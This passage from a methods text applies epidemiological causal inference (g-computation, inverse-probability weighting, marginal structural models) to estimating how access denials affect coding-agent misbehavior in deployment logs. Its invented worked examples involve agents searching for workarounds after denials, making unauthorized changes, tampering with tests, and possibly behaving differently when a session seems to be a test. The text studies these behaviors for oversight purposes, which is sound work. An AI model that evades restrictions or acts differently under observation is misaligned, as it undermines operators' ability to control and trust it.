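Starting too late is also a mistake. In an observational study that included women already taking hormone therapy, the therapy appeared to reduce the risk of heart disease. A later randomized trial found an increased risk, and so did a reanalysis of the original data that compared women starting the therapy with women not starting it. Women whom the therapy had harmed early were less likely to be in the first analysis. An investigator who begins with the second or third denial in each session would similarly miss agents that broke a rule after the first denial and were shut down.

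Time zero is especially hard to choose for the unexposed. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* notes this problem for people who never take a drug, and a session without a denial likewise has no denial from which to start counting. The target trial above avoids the problem by starting from the request, which occurs in both groups. If a session contains several eligible requests, an investigator can use the first, pick one at random, or treat each as the start of a separate trial. The last option uses more of the data, but the uncertainty estimates must then account for the same session appearing more than once.

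A session's early record can fit more than one regime. A session with one denial so far fits both "ask the user after two denials" and "ask the user after four". Hernán and Robins suggest placing a copy of the session in each group and dropping a copy once its record departs from its regime. Weights then correct for possible differences between the dropped and remaining copies.

### Different kinds of denial under one label

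The target trial specifies a denial that cites a security rule. A log might record only "access denied", which could also follow from a mistyped path or an outage at the permission server. This matters for consistency, the assumption that the outcome seen under an exposure is the one that setting that exposure would have produced. The objection runs as follows:

1. The effect of "access denied" compares $Y^{1}$, the outcome of a session with a denial, with $Y^{0}$, its outcome without one.
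2. The comparison has a definite value only if $Y^{1}$ does.
3. A denial can come from a typing error, a security rule or an outage.
4. These produce different messages and different results when the agent tries again, so the same session might end in misbehavior after one and not after another.
5. Therefore $Y^{1}$ has no definite value, and neither does the effect.

The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman made this argument about obesity in 2008. As *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* recounts, they held that observational studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency. Hernán and Robins illustrate the problem with Zeus, their patient from earlier, who gains 20 kilograms by the age of 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more, so "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" is too vague to determine whether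 he lives.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on the outcome. Hernán and Robins note that the biological causes of obesity may be irrelevant to its effect on job interviews, because an employer responds only to the applicant's appearance. Similarly, a language model chooses its next action from its context alone, so two denials that leave identical text there give the same probabilities for that action, whatever caused them. So when the outcome is the next action, only the wording distinguishes one version of the denial from another, and a full log records that wording. When the outcome covers the rest of the session, the underlying cause matters too, because an outage may clear up before the agent's next attempt, while a security rule will keep blocking it.

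No definition can list every detail. Researchers studying exercise don't specify whether people run clockwise or counterclockwise around a park, because they agree that it makes no difference. It is harder to know which details make no difference to a language model's behavior. An error code or a suggestion to contact an administrator might change what the model does next, and agreement among experts that such details are irrelevant is only weak evidence that they are.

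### Narrower definitions, or an average over versions

One way to answer the objection is to study each kind of denial separately. This makes the questions more precise but leaves fewer sessions to answer each one, and the log must contain the kind of denial being studied. For example, a company whose past denials all came from outages cannot learn from them what effect denials from a new security rule would have.

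The other reply denies that premise 4 leads to the conclusion. We can define $Y^{1}$ as the outcome under whichever version the session would have met. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, work this out for surgery performed by different surgeons. They write $Y(a,k^a)$ for a patient's outcome under treatment $a$ in version $k^a$, so that $Y(1,2)$ is the outcome of surgery by surgeon 2. If $K^{1}(1)$ is the surgeon whom the patient would have had, and there is only one version of no surgery, the overall effect is

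$$E[Y(1,K^{1}(1))]-E[Y(0)]$$

where $E$ stands for an average over all patients. Under the right conditions, the ordinary estimate of a treatment effect has this meaning, even if nobody recorded which surgeon operated.

The conditions include adjusting for anything that affects both the chance of treatment and the version received. In an example by VanderWeele and Hernán, a patient's health plan influences whether they have surgery and which surgeon they get, but doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. The true effect is 28.6 percentage points, and an analysis that ignores the plan gives 27.1. A customer's security settings could have the same effect in agent logs, since strict settings produce more denials and increase the share of denials that come from security rules.

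Even a correct average applies only to the mix of versions behind it. Suppose an agent makes an unauthorized change in 1% of sessions without a denial, and that two companies use it:

| Reason for the denial | Chance of an unauthorized change | Share of denials, company E | Share of denials, company F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| Security rule | 6% | 20% | 70% |
| Outage | 2% | 30% | 20% |
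| Average chance | | 2.3% | 4.7% |

The average effect of a denial is 1.3 points at company E and 3.7 at company F, although the agent is the same. Neither company could tell from its average that denials caused by typing errors do no harm, so either might spend money preventing them.

Averaging also becomes harder with repeated exposure. VanderWeele and Hernán warn that the version of an early treatment can confound the effect of a later one, and that the analyst then needs to know the version. They left a full analysis of that case to future research. This confounding is probably common in agent sessions, because the wording of one denial can affect both whether the agent tries again, and so meets another denial, and whether it misbehaves. Investigators therefore need the text of each message to estimate the effect of a whole exposure history.

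Some epidemiologists think the demand for well-defined interventions goes too far. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, note that researchers considered high cholesterol a cause of heart disease long before statins gave them an effective way to lower it. In a later exchange, Broadbent and colleagues object that the approach lacks a clear definition of an intervention. But an operator reading agent logs usually has particular changes in mind, such as a new permission or a reworded message, and can easily name them.

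The broader label can still be useful if several different changes have similar results. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes an argument that if several methods of losing weight work in different ways but improve health about equally, that supports the view that the weight loss itself is responsible. Likewise, if granting a permission, moving the file and repairing an unreliable server all reduced tampering by about the same amount, the denial itself would probably be the cause, and its exact wording would matter less.

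### Changing a denial without changing its history

Even when a denial is precisely worded, the agent's context still contains the earlier text that explains it. In an invented session, the opening instructions list the settings folder as read-only. At step 3, the agent lists the folder's permissions, which confirm this. At step 4, it tries to edit a file there, and the system denies the edit. To find $Y^{0}$, suppose we replace the denial with "file saved" and leave everything else unchanged.

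The transcript is now incoherent. Two earlier passages imply that the edit must fail, but a third records its success. If the agent then reads the file and finds the old contents, that adds another contradiction. The model may respond by checking its tools, treating the restriction as unenforced, or concluding that it is in a test. Its later behavior would show how it handles a contradictory record, but the operator wanted to know what it would do in a folder that was writable all along. Hernán and Robins find a similar oddity in simple comparisons of obese and non-obese people at age 40, which implicitly involve an obese person becoming slim in an instant.

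Making the folder writable from the start, and changing the instructions and the permission listing to match, would restore coherence. But the agent might then take different steps before reaching the file, or never list the permissions. The comparison would measure the effect of the folder's setting, including everything the agent does differently because of it, rather than the effect of the refusal at step 4. The effect of the setting is more useful to an operator deciding whether to change it.

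An investigator who wants to estimate the effect of the refusal itself can limit the study to points where either reply would make sense, for instance where the agent has seen nothing about the folder's permissions or where a server fails intermittently. In the target trial, this would be another eligibility condition. It would exclude sessions in which the agent knew of a restriction and tried to get past it anyway, which may worry the operator most.

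## Estimating the effect by g-computation

Suppose an operator wants to know how often a coding agent would break the rules if it met two access denials in every session, and how often if it met none. Past logs contain sessions of both kinds, but comparing them directly and applying the usual statistical correction give different wrong answers because of treatment-confounder feedback. The first denial changes what the agent does, which then affects both its chance of a second denial and its chance of misbehaving. G-computation accounts for this feedback by modeling how sessions unfold.

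### Two wrong answers from one log

An invented log contains 100,000 sessions. An early denial, $R_0$, occurs in 40% of them, chosen at random. The agent then searches for workarounds, $L$, in 20% of sessions without an early denial and 60% of sessions with one. A later denial, $R_1$, occurs in 30% of sessions without a search and 80% of sessions with one, since an agent that tries other routes runs into more restrictions. The early denial affects violations only through the search.

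| Early denial | Search | Later denial | Sessions | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 33,600 | 672 | 2% |
| No | No | Yes | 14,400 | 864 | 6% |
| No | Yes | No | 2,400 | 240 | 10% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 9,600 | 1,344 | 14% |
| Yes | No | No | 11,200 | 224 | 2% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4,800 | 288 | 6% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4,800 | 480 | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 19,200 | 2,688 | 14% |

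The 24,000 sessions with two denials contain 2,976 violations, or 12.4%. The 36,000 with no denials contain 912, or 2.5%. The gap is 9.9 percentage points, but the true effect is 7.2 points.

The direct comparison overstates the effect because searching leads to both later denials and violations. As a result, searching is too common in the sessions with two denials and too rare in those with none. The agent searched in 80% of the sessions with two denials, but would search in only 60% if the system denied it twice in every session. It searched in 7% of the sessions with no denials, but would search in 20% if the system never denied it.

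The usual correction is to compare sessions with the same value of $L$. Among sessions without a search, the violation rate is 6% with two denials and 2% with none. Among sessions with a search, the rates are 14% and 10%. The gap is 4.0 points in both groups, which is now too small. Holding the search fixed removes the confounding of the later denial, but it also removes the early denial's entire effect, because the early denial acts only by making the agent search. The early denial raises the chance of a search by 40 points, and a search raises the violation rate by 8 points, so the comparison misses 40% of 8, or 3.2 points. A regression of violations on the two denials and the search has the same defect, since it also compares sessions with the same value of $L$.

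Holding $L$ fixed can make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Hernán and Robins show this with an imaginary trial of 32,000 people with HIV, in which the drug has no effect on a final health score. Doctors assign the first treatment at random. They give the second with a probability of 80% if the patient's CD4 count is low and 40% if it is high. Patients treated twice score 13.3 points lower on average than patients never treated, and still score 8 points lower at each level of the CD4 count.

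Unmeasured immune damage lowers both the CD4 count and the score. The first treatment raises the count, so a patient whose count is low despite treatment probably has severe damage. Comparing that patient with an untreated patient who has the same low count makes the drug look harmful.

Task difficulty could have a similar effect in an agent log. An agent that searches for workarounds without first being denied probably has a hard task, while one that searches after a denial may just be reacting to the denial. Among sessions where the agent searches, those without an early denial would then involve hard tasks more often, so denials could appear to reduce misbehavior.

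Investigators can make a related mistake when they ask a language model to read a whole transcript and identify the step at fault. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) points out that later steps are consequences of the step in question, so conditioning on them biases the estimate. It argues that an analyst should condition only on what happened up to that step.

### The g-formula

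The g-formula applies this rule at each denial in turn. For two possible denials, it is

$$\Pr[Y^{r_0,r_1}=1]=\sum_{l}\Pr[Y=1\mid R_0=r_0,L=l,R_1=r_1]\;\Pr[L=l\mid R_0=r_0]$$

Here $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the early and later states that the regime sets, with 1 for a denial and 0 for none. The first factor is the violation rate in the log among sessions with a given history. The second is how often the agent searched, or did not, after the early state $r_0$. The direct comparison got this second factor wrong because it used the search rate among sessions whose later state also matched $r_1$.

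| Regime | Sessions without a search | Sessions with a search | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both denials | 40% × 6% = 2.4% | 60% × 14% = 8.4% | 10.8% |
| No denials | 80% × 2% = 1.6% | 20% × 10% = 2.0% | 3.6% |

The difference is 7.2 points, which matches the true effect. The whole log has 6,800 violations, a rate of 6.8%. Removing both denials would lower the rate to 3.6%, preventing 47% of violations.

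The formula follows from the assumptions in four steps:

1. By exchangeability, no unrecorded factor affects both the early denial and later misbehavior. Sessions with $R_0=r_0$ therefore represent all sessions, and $\Pr[Y^{r_0,r_1}=1]$ equals $\Pr[Y^{r_0,r_1}=1\mid R_0=r_0]$.
2. Splitting those sessions by whether the agent searched gives $\sum_l \Pr[Y^{r_0,r_1}=1\mid R_0=r_0,L=l]\,\Pr[L=l\mid R_0=r_0]$. This holds for any probabilities.
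3. Exchangeability also applies to the later denial. Among sessions with the same early state and the same value of $L$, those with $R_1=r_1$ represent the rest, so we can add $R_1=r_1$ to the condition in the first factor.
4. These sessions actually met the states $r_0$ and $r_1$. By consistency, $Y^{r_0,r_1}$ is then the recorded outcome $Y$.

The third assumption, positivity, is that a denial has some chance of occurring and some chance of not occurring after every relevant history. Without it, the formula may use the violation rate in an empty group, which is undefined. If something known at the start, such as the type of task, affects whether the early denial occurs, an analyst can follow the same steps within each type and average the results.

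These steps remain valid even if the search and the violation share a hidden cause, such as task difficulty, provided that it influences denials only through the recorded history. This is why the formula gives the right answer in the HIV example, where hidden immune damage biased the comparison at equal CD4 counts. A quarter of untreated patients have a high count and score 84, and the rest score 52, for an average of 60. Half of treated patients score 76 and half score 44, which also averages 60.

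The formula also covers regimes that depend on what the agent does. Suppose the system never denies the early request, and denies the later one only if the agent has been searching. The violation rate is then 80% × 2% plus 20% × 14%, or 4.4%. For regimes that involve chance, the formula averages over the possible states, weighting each by its probability under the regime. The partial repair described earlier, which halves the odds of every denial, makes early denials less common and so reduces the share of sessions with a search from 36% to 30%. Later denials also become rarer, and the violation rate falls from 6.8% to 5.7%. This repair would prevent about a sixth of violations, compared with almost half for a complete one.

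James Robins published the g-formula in 1986. The "g" refers to generalized treatment regimes, including those that respond to a patient's progress. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) traces the formula to his work as a physician testifying in workers' compensation cases, where he had to say whether a chemical had more probably than not caused an illness or death. Most biostatisticians at the time believed that only randomized trials could establish causes, and nobody could ethically assign people to harmful chemicals. Long exposures also raised the problem of feedback. Smoking causes emphysema, and emphysema helps predict both whether a person keeps smoking and when they die. Robins's work on the subject was rejected many times and did not appear in a major statistical journal until 1992.

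### Sessions with many steps

For a longer session, the formula multiplies one factor for each step:

$$\Pr[Y^{\bar r}=1]=\sum_{\bar l}\Pr[Y=1\mid \bar R=\bar r,\bar L=\bar l]\;\prod_{k=0}^{K}\Pr[L_k=l_k\mid \bar R_{k-1}=\bar r_{k-1},\bar L_{k-1}=\bar l_{k-1}]$$

A bar marks a whole history, so $\bar r$ is the full sequence of states that the regime sets. $L_k$ is everything recorded between one possible denial and the next, including the agent's actions. Even if $L_k$ were a single yes-or-no variable, 40 steps would give $2^{40}$ possible histories, and almost none of them would occur in any log. An analyst therefore replaces the table of rates with statistical models and replaces the sum with simulation:

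1. Decide which features of the history the models will use, such as the type of task, the earlier denials and what the agent has tried.
2. Fit models for the agent's next action given the history, for the environment's response given the history and that action, and for misbehavior.
3. Draw a starting point from the log, with its task and instructions.
4. Move forward one step at a time, drawing actions and responses from the models. Wherever the regime fixes the risky state, use the regime's value instead of the model's.
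5. Repeat this for perhaps 10,000 simulated sessions and take the share that contain misbehavior. Do the same for the other regime and subtract.
6. To measure the uncertainty, draw a new sample of whole sessions from the log, with repeats allowed, and redo every step from the model fitting onward. After a few hundred rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates gives an interval. This procedure is called the bootstrap.

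The bootstrap shows how much the estimate would vary from one log to another, but not whether the models are wrong, because every round uses the same kind of model. A partial check is to simulate sessions in which denials occur as they did in the log, then compare the violation rates. If the simulated rate is 9% and the log's is 6.8%, at least one model is faulty. A match is weaker evidence that the models are right, because simulating sessions with no denials may produce histories that were rare in the log, where the models had little data to fit.

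Analysts often fit one model to all steps together because this requires less data. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026), which applies the g-formula to intensive care, makes the usual assumption that the causal mechanisms are stable over time. That assumption is riskier for a coding agent because the harness may condense the context partway through a session. The models of the agent's actions should therefore include at least the step number and whether the context has been condensed.

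### Working backward from the outcome

A second way to compute the same formula starts at the end of the session and uses repeated regressions. For the "no denials" regime in the invented log, it takes two rounds:

1. Regress violations on the early denial, the search and the later denial. For every session, predict the chance of a violation with the later denial removed. The prediction is 2% if the agent did not search and 10% if it did.
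2. Regress these predictions on the early denial, and predict again with that denial removed. Among sessions without an early denial, 80% have a prediction of 2% and 20% have a prediction of 10%, which gives 3.6%.

This version doesn't need a separate model of how often the agent searches, because the second regression averages over the searches that occurred. This helps considerably when the history is text, since predicting one number is much easier than predicting the next page of a transcript. However, each regime requires a new chain of regressions, and errors in each regression carry over to the next. This version also produces no simulated sessions for an investigator to read and check.

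*OrthoGen* (2026), a paper on forecasting outcomes under series of treatments, explains why we can't simply predict the outcome from the history at one moment plus a planned series of later states. The adjustment at each later treatment needs the history up to that point, which has not yet occurred when we make the forecast. The simulation version generates these later histories, and the backward regression version averages over them.

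*Revisiting the g-null paradox* (McGrath, Young and Hernán, 2021) suggests backward regression and inverse-probability weighting as alternatives to forward simulation because they rely on different modeling assumptions. A large disagreement between methods is a sign that at least one set of models is wrong.

### Querying the agent, modeling the environment

In medicine, analysts have to estimate every part of the process from records because they cannot put a patient through the same history a thousand times and observe the responses. With a language-model agent, part of the process is a program that the investigator may still be able to run repeatedly on the same history.

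*PACT* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, divides a session into what the agent generates (its reasoning, tool calls and final answer) and the observations that the environment returns. If $h_k$ is the history before step $k$, $a_k$ the agent's output and $o_k$ the environment's response, the probability of a session is

$$\prod_k \underbrace{\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}_{\text{agent policy}}\;\underbrace{q(o_k\mid h_k,a_k)}_{\text{environment}}$$

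A regime such as "never denied" changes only part of $q$. The agent policy $\pi$ stays the same, so the investigator can give the model the recorded text up to some step and sample many possible next actions. This helps most with rare histories. Suppose only 12 sessions in the log reached a certain kind of state, and the agent tampers with a test in 10% of such states. An estimate from those sessions has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. Sampling 1,000 next actions from one of the recorded contexts gives an estimate for that context with a standard error of about 1 point, although other contexts of the same kind may have different rates.

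Querying the model works only if the same version is still running, with the same settings and the complete context. An outside investigator may not have access to a retired model or the encrypted parts of its reasoning. Someone also has to score the sampled actions, which takes a lot of work when misbehavior is rare.

The environment is harder to simulate. A statistical model can work with a few coded variables such as "denied" and "searched", but the agent needs the actual text of an error message, a folder listing or a user's reply. Some of this is easy to supply. For example, a permission rule gives the same result each time, so an investigator can apply it again. For users, live websites and other agents, the investigator needs a simulator, perhaps a second language model that writes plausible responses. If its responses seem artificial, the agent may treat the situation as a test and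 behave differently.

*From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar kind of simulator used in clinical research. These "world models" predict a patient's next condition from the present one and the treatment, and then simulate alternative treatments. A software environment is easier to copy than a patient, and if an investigator can restore it completely, running the real agent from the restored state makes most of this modeling unnecessary.

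Errors in a simulated environment accumulate. If the simulator produces an unrealistic tool result at 1% of steps, a third of sessions contain at least one by step 40, and 87% do by step 200. The result then stays in the agent's context. Many such errors will be harmless, and errors that affect both regimes equally will partly cancel when we subtract. The dangerous errors are those that reinforce themselves. If the simulator makes workarounds look slightly too promising, it will cause more searches, which lead to more denials and then to further searches. This inflates the violation rate much more in the regime that leaves later denials to the simulator than in the one that forbids them.

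### The g-null paradox

G-computation can also find an effect where there is none, even with complete records and unlimited data. *Estimation of Effects of Sequential Treatments by Reparameterizing Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Robins and Wasserman, 2013; first published in 1997) proves this for a trial of the HIV drug AZT. Patients receive a random first dose $a_0$. Doctors then check for anemia and assign a second dose $a_1$ at random, with probabilities that depend on the first dose and on whether the patient has anemia. The outcome is the patient's viral load at the end. AZT can cause anemia. Poor immune function, which nobody measures, causes both anemia and a high viral load.

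Suppose AZT has no effect on the virus. The g-formula must then give the same average viral load for every pair of doses. An analyst would typically fit a straight-line model for viral load and a logistic model, which has an S-shaped curve, for the chance of anemia. Putting them into the g-formula gives

$$\theta_0+\theta_1a_0+\theta_3a_1+\theta_2\,\frac{e^{\gamma_0+\gamma_1a_0}}{1+e^{\gamma_0+\gamma_1a_0}}$$

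For this to be the same at every dose, the last term has to disappear or cancel out. It can't disappear, because $\theta_2$ and $\gamma_1$ are both nonzero: anemia and viral load share a hidden cause, and AZT causes anemia. It can't cancel out, because $\theta_1a_0$ is a straight line in the dose and the last term is a curve. So when the drug has no effect, at least one of the two models must be wrong, and the probability of wrongly finding an effect approaches 1 as the trial grows. Robins and Wasserman add that including a few interaction terms would not solve the problem.

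The paradox is milder for a denial, because a denial either happens or doesn't. A straight line can pass through any two points, so the two terms can cancel if the coefficients happen to match exactly, as McGrath and colleagues note. The invented log avoids the paradox by using a separate rate for every combination of denials and search. The paradox returns when there are too many steps for such a table and the analyst summarizes the history instead, for example as the number of searches so far.

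McGrath and colleagues measured the damage in simulations with no treatment effect. Each of their 250 simulated data sets per scenario had 10,000 people, and the average outcome was 500. They compared three ways of using a patient's earlier covariate values: their average alone, the most recent values plus an average of the rest, and every value separately. For a treatment that people either take or don't take, the false effects were:

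| How the models use the history | 1 follow-up time | 5 follow-up times | 10 follow-up times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 4.3 | 18.2 | 21.1 |
| Recent values and an average | 1.4 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Every value separately | 1.4 | 4.7 | −1.1 |

With ten follow-up times, the 95% intervals from the second method contained the true value of zero in only 12% of data sets. The third method did well in this case, but its bias at ten follow-up times was −13.5 when the treatment could take any dose. An agent session may have hundreds of steps, and its history contains far more information than a list of yes-or-no values. A model that uses only the number of denials so far would resemble the crudest of these methods.

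Researchers disagree about how much the paradox matters in practice. Hernán and Robins observe that published analyses have still found null effects, presumably because the bias is small compared with random variation. An earlier simulation by Campbell and Gustafson also found no excess of false positives, although McGrath and colleagues point out that its samples were smaller than their own. These findings are less reassuring for agent logs, because a company may have millions of sessions. Random variation is then tiny, and even a small bias will look like a clear effect. McGrath and colleagues also show that the contradiction can occur when the second treatment works and the first doesn't, not only when neither has an effect.

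Replacing simple formulas with machine learning is not enough by itself. With many variables, the bias of flexible models can shrink more slowly than the random error as the data grows, which makes the intervals too narrow. Current methods therefore combine g-computation with weighting, so that errors in one part can offset errors in the other. *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* (2026) tests such a combined method on simulated patients who stay on or switch medication, and includes g-computation alone only as a benchmark.

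Before estimating the size of an effect, an investigator can test whether denials have any effect, and this test avoids the paradox. Under exchangeability, if denials have no effect on any session, violations must be unrelated to the early denial and, among sessions with the same early state and search, to the later denial. Robins called the check for these two associations the g-null test. In the invented log, the violation rate is 9.2% after an early denial and 5.2% without one. With 100,000 sessions, chance cannot explain that difference. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, the paradox also led Robins to develop further models that always allow for no effect.

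### Published applications

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have used g-computation or inverse-probability weighting to estimate the effects of risky states from the deployment logs of language-model agents. The closest work addresses other questions. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) causally evaluates how agents recover from failures, but in controlled benchmark environments. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) study a system that chooses a type of reasoning step, has a language model write it, and then chooses the next, to learn which choices lead to better arguments. Each choice depends on earlier ones, and they judged that this sequential confounding would complicate causal estimates, so they reported associations instead.

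Frauen and colleagues list this problem as an open challenge for agent systems. A suitable method would have to handle confounding that changes over time, tool outputs and documents that act as intermediate variables, and logs that contain few examples of the alternatives under study.

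## Estimating the effect by inverse-probability weighting

G-computation needs a model of how sessions unfold. Inverse-probability weighting keeps the recorded sessions as they are and changes how much each one counts. The main thing it has to model is the exposure probability, which is the chance of entering the risky state at a step given the recorded history. (Statisticians call it the propensity score.)

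Inverse-probability weighting resembles what pollsters do when a survey reaches only half as many young people as it should, and they count each young respondent twice. In the example log, the agent seldom met two denials in sessions where it did not search for workarounds, so the few such sessions with two denials have to be weighted more heavily to represent the rest.

### The example log again

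Each session's weight is one divided by the probability of its denials, given what the agent did. An early denial has a 40% probability. A later denial has an 80% probability if the agent searched and a 30% probability if it did not.

| Denials | Search | Sessions | Probability of these denials | Weight | Weighted sessions | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | 19,200 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 3.125 | 60,000 | 8,400 |
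| Both | No | 4,800 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 8.33 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| None | Yes | 2,400 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 8.33 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| None | No | 33,600 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 2.38 | 80,000 | 1,600 |

The sessions with two denials now represent 100,000 sessions with 10,800 violations, and those with none represent 100,000 sessions with 3,600. The violation rates are 10.8% and 3.6%, the same as in g-computation. Weighting has also corrected the search rate in sessions with two denials from 80% to 60%.

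To see why the methods agree, write out the share of sessions that have a particular history and end in a violation:

$$\Pr[R_0=r_0]\;\Pr[L=l\mid r_0]\;\Pr[R_1=r_1\mid r_0,l]\;\Pr[Y=1\mid r_0,l,r_1]$$

The weight divides this by the first and third factors. Summing what remains over the values of $l$ gives the g-formula. Hernán and Robins point out that this is only arithmetic, so the two methods give the same answer even when neither answer has a causal meaning. If the log omits a common cause of denials and violations, both methods will be wrong by the same amount.

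### Longer sessions and stabilized weights

With more steps, the weight is a product over all of them:

$$W=\prod_{k=0}^{K}\frac{1}{\Pr[R_k=r_k\mid \bar R_{k-1}=\bar r_{k-1},\bar L_k=\bar l_k]}$$

Here $r_k$ is the state the session actually met at step $k$, and the bars again mark whole histories. These products grow quickly. If each of 40 requests has a 10% chance of a denial, a session with no denials gets a weight of 68. But every session without denials would get the same weight, so the large weight doesn't correct for anything.

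Stabilized weights remove the part that depends only on the exposure history:

$$SW=\prod_{k=0}^{K}\frac{\Pr[R_k=r_k\mid \bar R_{k-1}=\bar r_{k-1}]}{\Pr[R_k=r_k\mid \bar R_{k-1}=\bar r_{k-1},\bar L_k=\bar l_k]}$$

The numerator of a stabilized weight is the probability of the observed state given only the earlier states. Across the eight kinds of session in the example log, the plain weights range from 2.08 to 12.5, while the stabilized weights range from 0.5 to 3 and average 1. The estimates are still 10.8% and 3.6%. Stabilizing narrows the confidence interval only when the analyst fits a model that combines information from several exposure histories, but such a model is nearly always necessary with more than a few steps.

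Stabilized weights give wrong estimates for regimes that respond to the agent's actions. For the earlier rule that denies only the later request, and only after a search, plain weights give the correct violation rate of 4.4%, while stabilized weights give 3.7%. Under this rule, sessions with and without a search have different exposure histories, so their stabilized weights have different numerators, and the weighted sample contains the two kinds of session in the wrong proportions.

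For a regime that involves chance, the factor at each step is the probability of the observed state under the regime divided by its probability in the log. If a repair halves the odds of every denial, this factor lies between 0.5 and 2. These weights give an estimate of 5.7% for the example log, which again matches g-computation.

### The model fitted afterwards

There are far more possible patterns of denials than sessions, so most patterns have no sessions to average. Analysts therefore fit a marginal structural model, which describes how the average potential outcome depends on the exposure history. For the example log it can be

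$$\Pr[Y^{r_0,r_1}=1]=\beta_0+\beta_1r_0+\beta_2r_1$$

We estimate the coefficients with an ordinary regression of violations on the two denials, weighting each session. The estimates are 3.6% for $\beta_0$, 3.2 percentage points for the early denial and 4.0 for the later one. Our earlier comparison of sessions with the same value of $L$ missed the 3.2-point effect. We leave the search out of this regression because the weights already adjust for it, and adding it would bring back the earlier bias. An analyst can include variables known at the start, such as the type of task, to find out whether denials matter more for some tasks.

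*Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) uses the same design with two exposures, but with a logistic curve instead of a straight line. With 40 steps, an analyst might include only the total number of denials in the model. That would be slightly wrong even in the example log, because an early denial alone gives a violation rate of 6.8% and a later denial alone gives 7.6%. The analyst can check this simplification by adding further terms, such as the number of recent denials or the square of the total, and testing whether their coefficients differ from zero.

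If denials have no effect, a model of this kind is correct whatever summary of the denials it uses, because it fits when the coefficients on that summary are zero. Weighting therefore avoids the g-null paradox.

The regression's usual standard errors are invalid because they treat a weight of 8 as eight independent sessions and ignore the correlation between steps of the same session. Robust standard errors measure how much the results vary between whole sessions. They are conservative here, so in large samples a 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time if the models are right. An alternative is to bootstrap, refitting the exposure model in every round.

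### Sessions that end early

Some sessions stop before the analyst can observe the outcome, perhaps because the user closes the window or the budget runs out. A session counts as complete once the agent finishes the task or misbehaves. Dropping the interrupted sessions can bias the result. Suppose the agent meets two denials in each of 1,000 sessions. It searches in 600 of them, with a violation rate of 14%, and does not search in the other 400, where the rate is 6%. The overall rate is 10.8%. If users close half of the search sessions before any violation can occur, the remaining 700 sessions contain 66 violations, a rate of 9.4%.

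The remedy is to count each surviving session with a search twice, which brings the rate back to 10.8%. In general, let $C_k$ be 1 if a session has been cut short by step $k$, and 0 otherwise. The additional weight is

$$W^{C}=\prod_{k=1}^{K+1}\frac{1}{\Pr[C_k=0\mid C_{k-1}=0,\bar R_{k-1},\bar L_{k-1}]}$$

Like the exposure weight, this weight has a stabilized form, whose numerator is the chance of continuing given only the earlier exposures. The analyst multiplies the two weights together.

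The result is an estimate of what would happen if nothing cut sessions short. It assumes that interrupted sessions resemble continuing ones with the same recorded history. This assumption fails if a user closes a session after noticing something odd on the screen, unless the log records what the user saw. It can also fail when monitors stop sessions because of the agent's behavior.

### Zidovudine and deaths from HIV

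*Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) applied these weights to data on 2,178 HIV-positive men who had study visits every six months. During follow-up, 1,296 of the men started zidovudine (AZT) and 750 died. The data had the same treatment-confounder feedback, because a low CD4 count made a man more likely both to start the drug and to die, and the drug affected later counts.

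The results compare the death rate of men on the drug with that of men not on it, so a ratio below 1 favors the drug:

| Analysis | Ratio of death rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Adjusted for each man's condition at the start | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Ordinary regression that also includes later CD4 counts and other measurements | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Weighted | 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

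Without adjustment, the drug seems to more than triple the death rate. In the weighted analysis, it appears to have reduced deaths. The ordinary regression that includes later measurements gives an even larger benefit, but its ratio has no causal interpretation because those measurements partly result from earlier treatment.

Hernán and colleagues split the follow-up into 143,194 person-months and fitted four logistic regressions, two for starting the drug and two for leaving the study. They could not estimate a separate baseline chance of starting for every month, so they let it vary smoothly over time. After 24 months, the stabilized weights ranged from 0.14 to 6.67, while the plain treatment weights ranged from 1.06 to 500, so one man could count as much as several hundred others. Both kinds gave nearly the same ratio, but the interval was 30% wider with plain weights.

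The study also shows that ordinary standard errors can be much too small. With plain weights, they gave an interval of 0.71 to 0.80, while robust standard errors gave 0.54 to 1.05. An investigator who relied on the ordinary interval would have reported a precise benefit, even though the robust interval includes a small harm.

This method depends on the study having measured every important reason for starting treatment. Hernán and colleagues assumed that it had, but acknowledged that in practice this assumption is never exactly true and sometimes not even approximately true.

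### Weights for states and weights for actions

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, has a similar method with a different purpose. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new agent would do from the logs of an old one. In the probability of a session, replacing the agent changes the agent policy $\pi$ and leaves the environment's part $q$ alone, so each recorded session gets the weight

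$$\prod_k\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_k\mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k\mid h_k)}$$

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, note that the environment's probabilities cancel here. If we keep the agent and change which states it meets, the agent's probabilities cancel instead:

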